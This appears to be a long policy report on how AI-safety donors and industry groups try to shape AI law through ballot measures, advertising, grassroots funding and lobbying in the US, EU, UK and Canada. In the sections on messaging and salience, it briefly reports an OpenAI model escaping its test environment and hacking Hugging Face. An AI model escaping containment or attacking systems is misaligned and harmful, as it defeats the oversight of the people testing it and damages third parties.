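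The initiative may have helped produce the law, but the evidence is thin. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) described OpenAI as having moved from opposing state AI laws to helping write them. The legislature had already passed a similar bill in 2025 without any ballot threat. This time, the governor signed the bill and OpenAI publicly supported it.

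Oldham's two proposals came closer than any others to putting frontier AI safety before voters. His licensing commission could have audited companies and stopped them from expanding a model's capabilities. He had no campaign experience or money, and said he wrote the texts with help from chatbots to raise awareness. OpenAI asked the state's campaign finance regulator to investigate his connections, which included a stepsister at Anthropic. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026) reported that he withdrew both measures in February, blaming "threats and intimidation". Anthropic said it had nothing to do with the proposals and also opposed them. A donor who funds a strict licensing measure can therefore expect opposition from Anthropic, where many safety donors work.

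### The data centre votes

In November, voters decided local ballot measures on the AI industry's data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 such measures in Ballotpedia's records, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Voters approved 27 restrictions, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 measures that favoured development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people, which rejected a review requirement for large industrial projects.

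Other totals are slightly higher. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reported 44 restrictive results and one favourable one, using figures from the polling firm Redbud Consulting. According to Redbud's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the firm started with lists from Ballotpedia and MultiState and added measures from county offices and local reporting, which probably accounts for the extra four. The syndicated story on NDTV Profit gives 43 cities. Both lists cover fewer than 43 places, because Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four measures and Adams County on two, so the figure is probably an early count of measures. Harwood is the only exception in both trackers, so the choice of total makes little difference.

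The results are less sweeping than 40 out of 41 suggests. Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, and 21 were in Ohio. More than half came from citizens' petitions, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and people rarely petition against projects that are popular locally. The votes will also do little to slow AI in the near term, because state law often protects projects that already have approval. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that more than 300 local bans had delayed three projects totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while developers expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027.

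The data centre votes are weak evidence about how voters would treat wider AI rules. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found that the measures dealt mostly with electricity demand, the size of sites, farmland and residents' say over approvals. The usual cap was 25 megawatts, which is meant to allow ordinary data centres but keep out the giant campuses that AI companies want. A voter who expects a higher electricity bill or constant noise has a personal reason to support such a cap, whatever she thinks of AI, but rules on testing frontier models offer her no such immediate benefit. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) observed that the data centre measures were the closest AI came to being on the ballot directly, so nobody yet knows how a safety measure would do.

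The ballot measures show that the industry's opposition can fail badly. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Mother Jones repeated the figure without a breakdown, and if the campaigners' budget was very small, the industry's spending may still have been modest. Even if the ratio was only ten to one, outspending the campaigners did not save a project that local people already disliked.

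### Money for a measure and money against it

Political scientists used to think that spending could defeat a measure but rarely pass one. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) examined more than 150 measures in eight states and found that business groups were much better at blocking proposals than at passing their own. On that evidence, safety donors would be wasting money by backing an initiative that the AI industry opposed.

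Later work weakened this conclusion. Supporters tend to spend most when their measure is in trouble, so heavy spending is associated with defeat even if it gains votes. John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser accounted for this in *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), which covered California measures from 1976 to 2004, and found that spending on either side had a strong effect. Thomas Stratmann (2006) had reached a similar result by comparing television advertising on the same measures in different parts of California. He found that advertisements in favour worked at least as well as those against.

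The best evidence on ballot measures is a field experiment by Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton, who randomised a political group's mailings in Oregon's 2008 election. The programme involved about 18% of the state's households. The mail won votes for some measures and against others, and they estimated that two initiatives would have passed without the mail. The result fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaign contact changes more votes on ballot measures than in general elections.

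A dollar spent for a ballot measure may well do as much as a dollar spent against it. Supporters still have the harder task, because unsure voters tend to vote no and opponents need only raise doubts about one clause. California's two sports-betting measures of 2022 are the most expensive example. Native American tribes backed one to allow betting in person at their casinos, and DraftKings, FanDuel and other companies backed the other, to allow it online. The campaigns together raised more than $450 million and spent much of it attacking each other's measures. About a third of voters supported the tribes' measure, and fewer than a fifth supported the companies'. Common Sense Media and OpenAI had reason to fear a similar result if they ran rival measures.

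Florida's 2024 marijuana amendment failed for a different reason: a majority voted yes, but Florida requires 60% for an amendment. The amendment's supporters had a $153 million campaign, almost $145 million of it from one cannabis company, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *American voters cast ballots on more than 140 measures*. Well-funded measures can also win, as Proposition 22 did. Donors to a safety measure in California would need $8 million for signatures, then perhaps $100 million or more for the autumn campaign if the large AI companies decided to fight it.

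### Laws that are hard to change

California's legislature cannot amend an initiative without going back to voters unless the initiative allows it. The merged children's measure would have permitted changes by a two-thirds vote and the governor's signature. As LAist reported, Bennett told the broadcaster KQED that this could prevent lawmakers from responding to new dangers within "a year or two". Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the state's existing chatbot law, also wanted the legislature to handle the matter. Democrats have lately held more than two thirds of both chambers, so they could reach the threshold on their own, but the companies could block a change by winning over only a few of them.

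Being hard to amend would hurt frontier AI rules more than most, since a better training method could make a threshold like SB 53's 10^26 calculations meaningless within a few years. A well-drafted initiative would let a state agency update such thresholds. The difficulty of amending an initiative would also make it harder for lawmakers to weaken the rules, as Colorado's did with its AI law in May 2026.

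Voters' approval does not protect a law from court challenges either. Opponents challenged Proposition 22 soon after it passed, and a judge ruled it unconstitutional in 2021. The state supreme court upheld it in 2024, almost four years after the vote. Federal preemption would override an initiative as easily as an ordinary state law, so a safety donor could spend $100 million on a measure that a single clause in a federal law later overrides.

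### A measure as a bargaining threat

An initiative can succeed without going to voters. California lets proponents withdraw a measure until it formally qualifies in late June, which gives legislators time to offer a bill in exchange. In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart spent about $3 million collecting signatures for a data privacy initiative. He withdrew it after the legislature passed a privacy law within a week of making a deal with him. That summer the soft drink industry also dropped a measure that would have made local taxes harder to raise, after lawmakers banned new local soda taxes until 2031.

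James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, openly wanted a similar result. In Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026), he said that "in an ideal world" the legislature would pass such rules on a fast track. Bennett thought Steyer had bargained badly. In Bennett's experience, advocates start with a proposal that alarms companies and soften it in return for a law, but Steyer had softened his before the legislature acted. OpenAI also had less to fear from a measure it had helped write.

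Safety donors' best use of the initiative process is probably to propose a strong measure that they are prepared to withdraw in exchange for legislation. This would cost about as much as Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores, and it could win a law that the legislature can still amend. The threat of a ballot measure works only if the companies believe that the donors would also pay for the autumn campaign, which the new AI fortunes could make credible.

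## Advertising campaigns and paid grassroots groups

Donors can also try to change opinion when no election or ballot measure is pending. They can buy advertisements, or recruit people who already agree with them and help those people pressure politicians.

### The campaigns and their budgets

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, launched a campaign called Protect What's Human in February 2026. The campaign could cost up to $8 million and would start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). FLI spent $1.2 million of this on television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina (Cardinal & Pine, 2026), or about 11 cents per resident.

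The industry's counterpart is Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future. It started in October 2025 as a 501(c)(4) that would run issue advertisements without having to name its donors (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). A month later the network began a $10 million campaign for a national law that would override state laws (Newsio, *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, 2025). By the end of August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million in cash, more than six times FLI's maximum. It was also starting to defend data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin (Axios, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, 2026).

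The safety side has money for advertising beyond FLI's budget, because Public First Action can spend Anthropic's $40 million on issue advertising, though not on elections.

Smaller groups combine advertising with other work. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told the podcaster Liron Shapira that the alliance does press work, lobbying and organising. He said its biggest challenge was capacity, because so many people were offering to help. ControlAI, a London campaign group, has paid video creators to talk about the dangers of AI systems far more capable than humans and to direct viewers to a form for writing to their legislators.

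### Which messages change minds, and for how long

Safety advocates have to decide whether to advertise about the danger that worries them most, which is existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), researchers from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

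Marketing professionals founded Seismic, which gives them some incentive to conclude that the movement needs better marketing. But an independent poll also suggests this. In October 2026, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, while 65% saw a high risk of many lost jobs and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

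A message can include both current harms and catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose members turned a dial to rate each part of a message as they heard it. The story that worked with both conservative and liberal men and women began with current troubles such as job losses and harm to children, then described the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and only then turned to catastrophe. Dial tests show what a small group liked hearing, not what changed their minds.

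Talking about extinction doesn't seem to distract people from nearer harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms.

The opposite mistake is probably more likely. FLI's advertisement praises the hands that "carve, shape, teach and care" and argues that machines cannot take pride in a day's work. It may persuade viewers to support a law protecting jobs without giving them an opinion on testing frontier models. The Center for AI Safety took a blunter approach in 2025 when it hired John Sherman as its spokesman. He promised to tell people that extinction from AI was "not academic or remote", according to its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*.

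Experiments on other political subjects give an idea of how large and lasting the effects might be. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults either read a persuasive message or discussed the issue with a chatbot. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 percentage points more than reading a message did. That was a 41% advantage, so the message alone must have moved opinion by about seven points. A month later, 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained. If the effect of written messages fades at the same rate, fewer than three of the seven points would remain after a month.

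Most of the effect disappears over a longer period. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up with its participants in September 2026, for some of them more than four months after the experiment. About 14% of the AI persuaders' original effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Participants in these studies were paid for their attention and television viewers are not, so a real advertisement probably has less effect. The television advertisements that Gerber and colleagues randomised in 2006 lost their effect within a week. An FLI advertisement in February can therefore help a bill that comes to a vote in March, but it is unlikely to influence anyone's vote in November.

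Longer exposure may have a larger effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard book talk estimated the risk before and after the talk, and their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The survey had no control group, and an audience with a starting median of 50% is not typical of the public.

### What a minute of attention costs

In 2025 Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare videos about AI safety with ordinary advertising. Austin Chen helps run Manifund, a platform that funds such projects, and Marcus Abramovitch recommends grants on it. They started with the number of minutes people had watched and multiplied it by three weights:

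- Audience, where an average person counts as 1 and somebody with more influence or resources counts for more.
- Fidelity, which measures how well the video conveys an important message. A typical video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, counts as 1.
- Alignment, which runs from 1 for exactly the message the donor wants to −1 for its opposite.

They then divided the result by what the videos had cost, including the value of the creators' time.

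| Way to buy attention | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels | 150–300, after weighting | Channels' views and costs |
| Super Bowl advertisement | 8, or 24 after weighting | $8 million for 30 seconds and 120 million viewers |
| Promoting a YouTube video | 8 | 3 cents for a 15-second view |
| Paying people to watch | 10 | World average income of about $6 an hour |

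Much of the channels' advantage comes from the weights. Abramovitch estimated that Miles's videos cost about $1 million and earned 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or 32 per dollar, which is four times the rate for paid promotion before counting the cost of making the promoted video. The rest of Miles's lead depends on a judgement that each of his viewers is worth 12 average people. Nearly everyone Abramovitch asked about AI safety communicators named Miles first, and a few said his videos had helped lead them to careers in the field.

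The data also had errors. One creator replied that the comparison had understated his viewing time tenfold and overstated his costs threefold, and that his short videos earned 389 weighted minutes per dollar, not 18. He added that the comparison credited FLI's podcast with 17 million views when the true number was nearer one million, and that some podcasts had bought part of their audience through advertising. Abramovitch warned that he had measured average cost, not the return on the next dollar.

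Rational Animations, the most expensive channel he described, had spent $4.4 million in total, so a donor with $50 million would run out of good creators to fund long before running out of money. Paid promotion has no such limit, but it buys little viewing per person. At eight minutes per dollar, $10 million buys about 14 seconds for each American.

### Opinion and salience

Most Americans agreed with the safety side before anyone bought these advertisements. In July 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to a poll for a think tank that favours caution (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). By December 2025, two months before FLI's campaign began, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years (Fox News, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

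Later polls found similar majorities. In October 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a CNBC survey reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, 52% of registered voters favoured pausing advanced AI development until Congress passes rules, and 32% were opposed. About two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to do harm.

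In a September survey reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few Americans wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The industry's advertisements about beating China therefore appeal to a belief many worried people already hold. Even so, Steinhauser told Shapira that "all of the money in the world" from big technology companies probably wouldn't change opinion much, because people distrust the source.

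If he is right, the same ceiling affects safety advertising, since the people it could most easily persuade already agree. Safety donors lack salience, the importance voters give an issue when they choose a candidate. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reported that more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, but a voter can name several major factors. In the same exit poll, about nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to choose one issue, most picked the economy or the state of democracy.

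In NBC's exit poll, voters also chose the country's most important problem from six options. The economy got 39% and the state of democracy 33%, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), a Romanian report. AI was not an option, so the result reflects the pollsters' priorities more than how many voters would have named AI.

Campaigns keep sending the appeals that bring in money, so their fundraising emails are one measure of an issue's salience. Hashim writes in *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* that Andy Hall, who writes the newsletter Free Systems, found that only 0.7% of Democrats' fundraising emails were substantively about AI, though the number was growing quickly.

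Advertising may be a poor way to raise the salience of AI. The Hugging Face attack received more attention than any advertiser could have bought. In an experiment published in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White chose the subject and randomised the week of some articles in 48 mostly small American news outlets. When a few outlets covered a subject together, discussion of it on Twitter rose by about a fifth on the first day. More discussion may not change votes, but the result suggests that paying for investigative reporting on AI could make people talk about it.

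### What makes a group astroturf

The other way to raise salience is to show politicians that some constituents care enough to act. Whether a grassroots group convinces them depends on who chooses its goals, who pays for it and whether its members are real.

Build American AI claimed 500,000 "grassroots advocates" in February 2026 and wanted a million by the end of May, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026). Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group spent $500,000 to $600,000 on online ads to collect their details, or a little over a dollar a name. The group says its supporters call and write to Congress, but they give no money. Some of the ads said "Congress must act now" and could have attracted people who wanted stricter rules.

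Brad Carson of Public First, who runs the rival network, called the list "vaporware", a term for software that a company announces but never delivers. The names do seem to belong to real people, though. The stronger objection is that the funders chose the goals before anyone signed up.

Coinbase founded a similar group, Stand With Crypto, which graded candidates, set up local chapters and brought supporters to the Capitol. Transformer argued that the group was useful even though few "crypto voters" existed, because it let politicians and journalists talk about those voters instead of a few executives.

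*Grassroots for Hire* (2014), by the sociologist Edward Walker, examines the consultants who organise campaigns like these. About 40% of the 500 largest American companies had hired one. The consultants mostly look for people who are already active in politics and likely to agree with the client. Those who respond are therefore usually sincere, but the client chooses the cause and the timing, and people without a wealthy sponsor go unheard.

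Steinhauser's own history shows that a movement can have both national funding and independent local groups. He helped build the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, while working for FreedomWorks, a national advocacy group with wealthy donors. Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson, who studied the movement, counted nearly a thousand local groups whose members met regularly and chose their own projects. Many members wanted to protect Social Security and Medicare, while some of the national organisations wanted to privatise them.

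### What patrons do to movements

Sociologists have studied for decades whether foundations tame the movements they fund. In 1986 Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert traced foundation grants to the Black civil rights movement from the 1950s to 1980. They found that the grants followed protest rather than starting it. Most of the money went to moderate organisations with professional staff, which steered the movement towards lawsuits and lobbying. AI safety funders might produce the same result without intending to, because groups that write reports are easier to assess than groups that protest outside laboratories.

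Megan Ming Francis made a stronger charge in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), arguing that the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, helped turn the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) towards the fight against segregated schools. In the 1920s the NAACP concentrated on lynching and mob violence, but it badly needed money, and the fund was more interested in education and labour. Francis called this process "movement capture".

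The historian John Fabian Witt disagreed. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP, sat on the fund's board, so he could influence the funders as well as be influenced by them. The school lawsuits also led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against school segregation. Even if Francis is right about the influence, it is hard to say whether Black Americans would have been better off without the grant.

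### What happens when people learn who paid

Hiding who sponsors a message can help it influence people, at least briefly. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler (2015) found that an attack advertisement from an unknown group persuaded people more than one from a candidate, and that telling people about the group's donors reduced this advantage. In an experiment published in 2011, Charles Cho and colleagues showed people websites from either real environmental groups or corporate imitations. Those who saw the imitations became less certain about what causes climate change.

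In experiments reported in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Americans and Britons also judged outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when they learned it was meant to persuade them. Their willingness to take part fell only a little, and in the United States the fall was too small to distinguish from zero.

A donor who cares only about next month's vote therefore has a reason to stay hidden. A group that hopes to work with the same legislators for ten years has more to lose by hiding, because an opponent who finds out can use the secrecy to discredit the rest of the group's work. The safety group that routed election spending through a Latino-focused PAC took that risk.

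### PauseAI, Guardrails Alliance and Coefficient's grantees

David Sacks has charged that rich donors manufactured public distrust of AI. That does not fit PauseAI well, because its volunteers want a halt that would hurt the lab shareholders who could be its richest donors. Holly Elmore, who founded its American branch, has criticised safety advocates for working at the labs at all. PauseAI's difficulty is that its volunteers are a tiny fraction of the 52% of voters who favour a pause.

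Guardrails Alliance is open to a different accusation, because some of its money comes from employees of the industry it campaigns against. Those employees may sincerely want limits on their employers. Unions also fund the group, and their members can vote out their leaders, but those members joined for better pay and conditions, not to decide which members of Congress to defeat. Guardrails Alliance is better described as a professional campaign with some accountable donors than as a movement.

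Coefficient Giving's best-known controversy began in October 2023, when Politico reported that its money supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics thought a billionaire was paying for staff who would prioritize speculative catastrophes over present harms. Horizon has said it does not direct its fellows' work.

Most of Coefficient's grantees in this field are research and policy organisations that don't claim to speak for a mass membership, so "astroturf" doesn't describe them. Dependence on a common funder is the more serious problem. If ten institutes that share one endorse a bill, a legislator may think she has heard ten independent opinions.

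FLI is harder to classify. Its website says Protect What's Human will start "a pro-human movement" with a national advertising campaign, so the sponsor and its message came before the members. But FLI puts its own name on the campaign, and more than 650 people attended its assembly in Washington. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were all "fighting for the same thing". Famous allies from both parties make the coalition broad, but they are not evidence that people in Iowa would keep organising after the advertisements stopped.

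### Funding that leaves a group independent

No experiment has compared ways of funding a movement, so the advice here comes from cases like these and from the incentives involved.

Unrestricted grants over several years give a group more freedom than grants for a particular project. The Garland Fund's money was for a specific legal campaign, and general support would have let the NAACP spend more on fighting lynching if its leaders had wanted to. A group is also freer when it has many donors, because it can survive losing one who provides a tenth of its budget but not one who provides most of it.

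Members' dues are the clearest evidence of support. If 10,000 people pay $50 a year, they raise $500,000, about what Build American AI spent to collect its first half million names. A legislator has much better reason to take the 10,000 members seriously than the list of names. Recruiting them takes years, but a large donor can speed this up by matching dues, and the group's income will still depend on keeping its members.

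An endowment lets a group ignore donors who dislike its campaigns, but it does not make the group accountable to anyone else. Much of FLI's money came from a single 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, which FLI valued at about $665 million, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. FLI has no dues-paying members to correct it. A group endowed with Anthropic stock should sell the shares promptly, because otherwise a rule that hurt the company would also cut the group's budget.

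A donor who funds an independent movement because she fears that humans will lose control of advanced AI may find that its members would rather oppose a local data centre.

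## Brussels, London and other capitals

British law would have stopped most of what Leading the Future and Public First did in 2026, and Brussels has no real equivalent of an American congressional race. Donors who want to change AI law outside the United States have to rely mainly on lobbying, expert advice and public campaigns. These cost far less than American elections, so a modest gift can pay for much of the AI safety advocacy in a capital.

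### Who lobbies Brussels

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws, which the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers then amend and pass. The three institutions run a Transparency Register, in which lobbying organisations declare their interests and budgets. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the Parliament, points out that the law doesn't require anyone to register and that the EU has no effective sanctions. But senior Commission officials are supposed to meet only registered lobbyists, so most serious lobbyists sign up.

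Two watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, add up what technology companies declare. Their totals differ because they cover different groups.

| Who | Declared EU lobbying per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ten biggest technology spenders | €49 million | October 2025 |
| 23 technology companies and associations that each declare at least €1 million | €73 million | May 2026 |
| Whole digital industry | €151 million | October 2025 |

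The top-ten figure comes from Euronews (2025), and the middle one from LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). The whole industry declared €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), so its declared spending rose by more than half in four years. Meta declares over €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. These budgets also cover privacy, competition and other subjects. The data are also rough. LobbyControl thought at least 16 of the 189 companies and associations declaring €1 million or more had reported implausibly high sums, and it suspects other companies of declaring too little.

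The EU Transparency Register doesn't show how much AI safety groups spend on lobbying. Companies estimate their lobbying costs, while nonprofits that represent no commercial interest declare their whole budget and main funders. The Future of Life Institute's entry therefore includes its work on other subjects and isn't comparable with Meta's.

In 2025, companies held 40% of lobbyists' meetings with European commissioners' personal staff, business associations 29%, and nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) of every kind 16%, down from 22% under the previous Commission. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reported that there were 890 full-time technology lobbyists and that AI rules often came up in their meetings. Records for the European Parliament are less complete. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026)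 found that only slightly over half of members log their meetings in a way that researchers can match to the EU's lobbying register.

### The delay of the high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. Companies originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply with most of them.

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, named the EU's AI Act as a target for deregulation in a report on Europe's competitiveness. Less than two weeks later Meta organised an open letter, "EU needs AI", presented as representing European businesses. LobbyControl says at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, took money from it or had a close partnership with it. The Commission then held five workshops to gather views on simplifying its digital rules. Of the 138 people who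 attended, 114 came from companies and nine from civil society groups.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, in November 2025. The part that amended the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun six days later.

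| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Duties since August 2025 | No delay |

The omnibus gave companies 12 to 16 extra months and also introduced two bans, a gain for people who wanted stricter rules. But Meta told the Irish government, which was about to chair the Council, that the omnibus "falls significantly short" and asked for a complete overhaul of the EU's digital rules.

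In January 2026 the two watchdogs, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, published an article-by-article comparison of the omnibus with the companies' demands. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026) listed the comparison among its allegations against the industry. The overlap is suggestive, but the Commission had other reasons to delay. Draghi's support had already given the idea credibility, and the technical standards that companies were meant to follow were late.

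The last row of the table matters most to AI safety donors. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code's safety chapter calls for outside evaluation of models in many cases, a requirement that California's legislators removed from SB 53.

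The EU AI Act nearly lost its rules for foundation models in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving such models to industry self-regulation, partly to protect European start-ups. Lobbying on EU law therefore also takes place in Paris, Berlin and Rome, and a donor who pays only for staff in Brussels would miss much of it.

### What British election law allows

British law limits spending during the year before a general election. These limits applied in 2024:

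| Spender | Limit |
|---|---|
| A party that contests every seat in Great Britain | £34.1 million |
| A non-party campaigner across the whole UK | About £762,000 |
| A non-party campaigner in one constituency | £17,553 |
| A non-party campaigner for or against one candidate | £700 |

A British group could spend at most £700 defending a candidate, whereas Public First spent $15 million defending Alex Bores. Non-party campaigners may pay for regulated election work only with money from donors who could also give to a party, mainly registered voters, British companies and trade unions. Americans therefore can't fund this work, just as US law bars most foreign nationals from funding American election campaigns.

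The Representation of the People Bill would tighten the rules on donations. It was still before a committee of the House of Lords on 26 November 2026, by which time the government had proposed almost 300 amendments, according to Picton and Hawley (2026), in *Loose ends*. As it stood, the bill would change four things:

- British citizens who live abroad could give no more than £100,000 a year. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Foreign Interference in UK Politics*, a critic of the government objected that this would apply retrospectively from March 2026.
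- Only companies that eligible voters own or control could donate, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *New Representation of the People Bill*.
- A company could give no more than two years' revenue, according to MHCLG's *Tougher measures on political finance through the Representation of the People Bill* (2026), a post by the housing and local government ministry. An official ethics committee had recommended a limit based on profit.
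- Parties would have to refuse donations in cryptocurrency, under a clause printed in Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026).

A British researcher at Anthropic in San Francisco could once have given a party any amount, but would face the £100,000 cap. The British subsidiaries of American labs would probably fail the ownership test. A loss-making British AI start-up could still donate, because its limit depends on revenue. A rich voter living in Britain could still give any amount, because the bill left the Commons without a general cap. Ministers asked for a review of campaign spending instead, according to Unlock Democracy's *Democracy campaigners warn of missed opportunities*.

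These limits do not apply to briefing ministers or members of parliament, and foreigners may fund such briefings freely. Charities may also campaign for changes in the law when doing so serves their purposes. The Charity Commission sets no percentage limit like the American one, but a charity may not support a party or make political campaigning its only continuing activity. ControlAI, the London group that pays video creators to discuss AI risk, is not registered as a charity in Britain, so its donors get no tax relief.

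### ControlAI's campaign in Westminster

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In late 2024, its staff began writing to British lawmakers they had never met to offer briefings on the risk of human extinction. After each meeting, they asked the lawmaker to sign a short public statement.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the most detailed account of the results. Both disclose a conflict of interest, since they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. About three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees did this work, and nearly half of the unconvinced politicians they met later signed.

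The campaign was cheap. Three advisers worked on it for sixteen months, a total of four years' work. At £100,000 a year each, including overheads, it would have cost £400,000, or £3,200 per signature. That rate is probably generous, because ControlAI describes its staff as remarkably junior. Counting twelve people's time raises the cost to about £1.6 million, or £12,800 per signature, but that includes work in other countries. The $19 million that safety super PACs spent on Bores would pay three such advisers for more than 40 years.

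ControlAI's statement warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but it asks only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the government had already promised. A lawmaker can sign it without supporting a ban, so a signature shows less support for ControlAI's aims than it might seem to. The 93 Westminster signatories are split almost equally between the two chambers, so about 7% of the House of Commons has signed.

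The campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which eleven MPs co-sponsored in March 2026, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May. British governments with a majority can defeat almost any amendment they oppose, so the campaign needs to persuade ministers, who already meet often with industry lobbyists. Official records for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Many of the industry meetings were probably about investment, not safety rules.

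lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it recruited lawmakers unusually fast. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took more than five years to sign up 246. But Friends of the Earth's Big Ask won the Climate Change Act in three and a half years, with at least 120 staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. Britain has no binding law on frontier AI, so ControlAI's method has not yet passed that test.

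The next signatures may also cost more, because politicians who accept a briefing about extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. Emails from the public have achieved less per contact than briefings. British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which produced perhaps five to ten signatories.

### Ottawa and the middle-powers fund

ControlAI has tested the method in other countries. In its funding proposal, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence), it reports that one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 Canadian lawmakers in about half a year. It also says that in February 2026 the employee met more representatives than any other lobbyist in Ottawa. Canadian law bars companies and unions from giving to parties and caps individual gifts below C$1,800 a year, so a lobbyist there doesn't have to compete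 with large donors.

The briefings led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) lists two people from ControlAI and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute among the witnesses. The hearings put the subject on the parliamentary record, though much of the testimony came from people who already agreed with the campaign.

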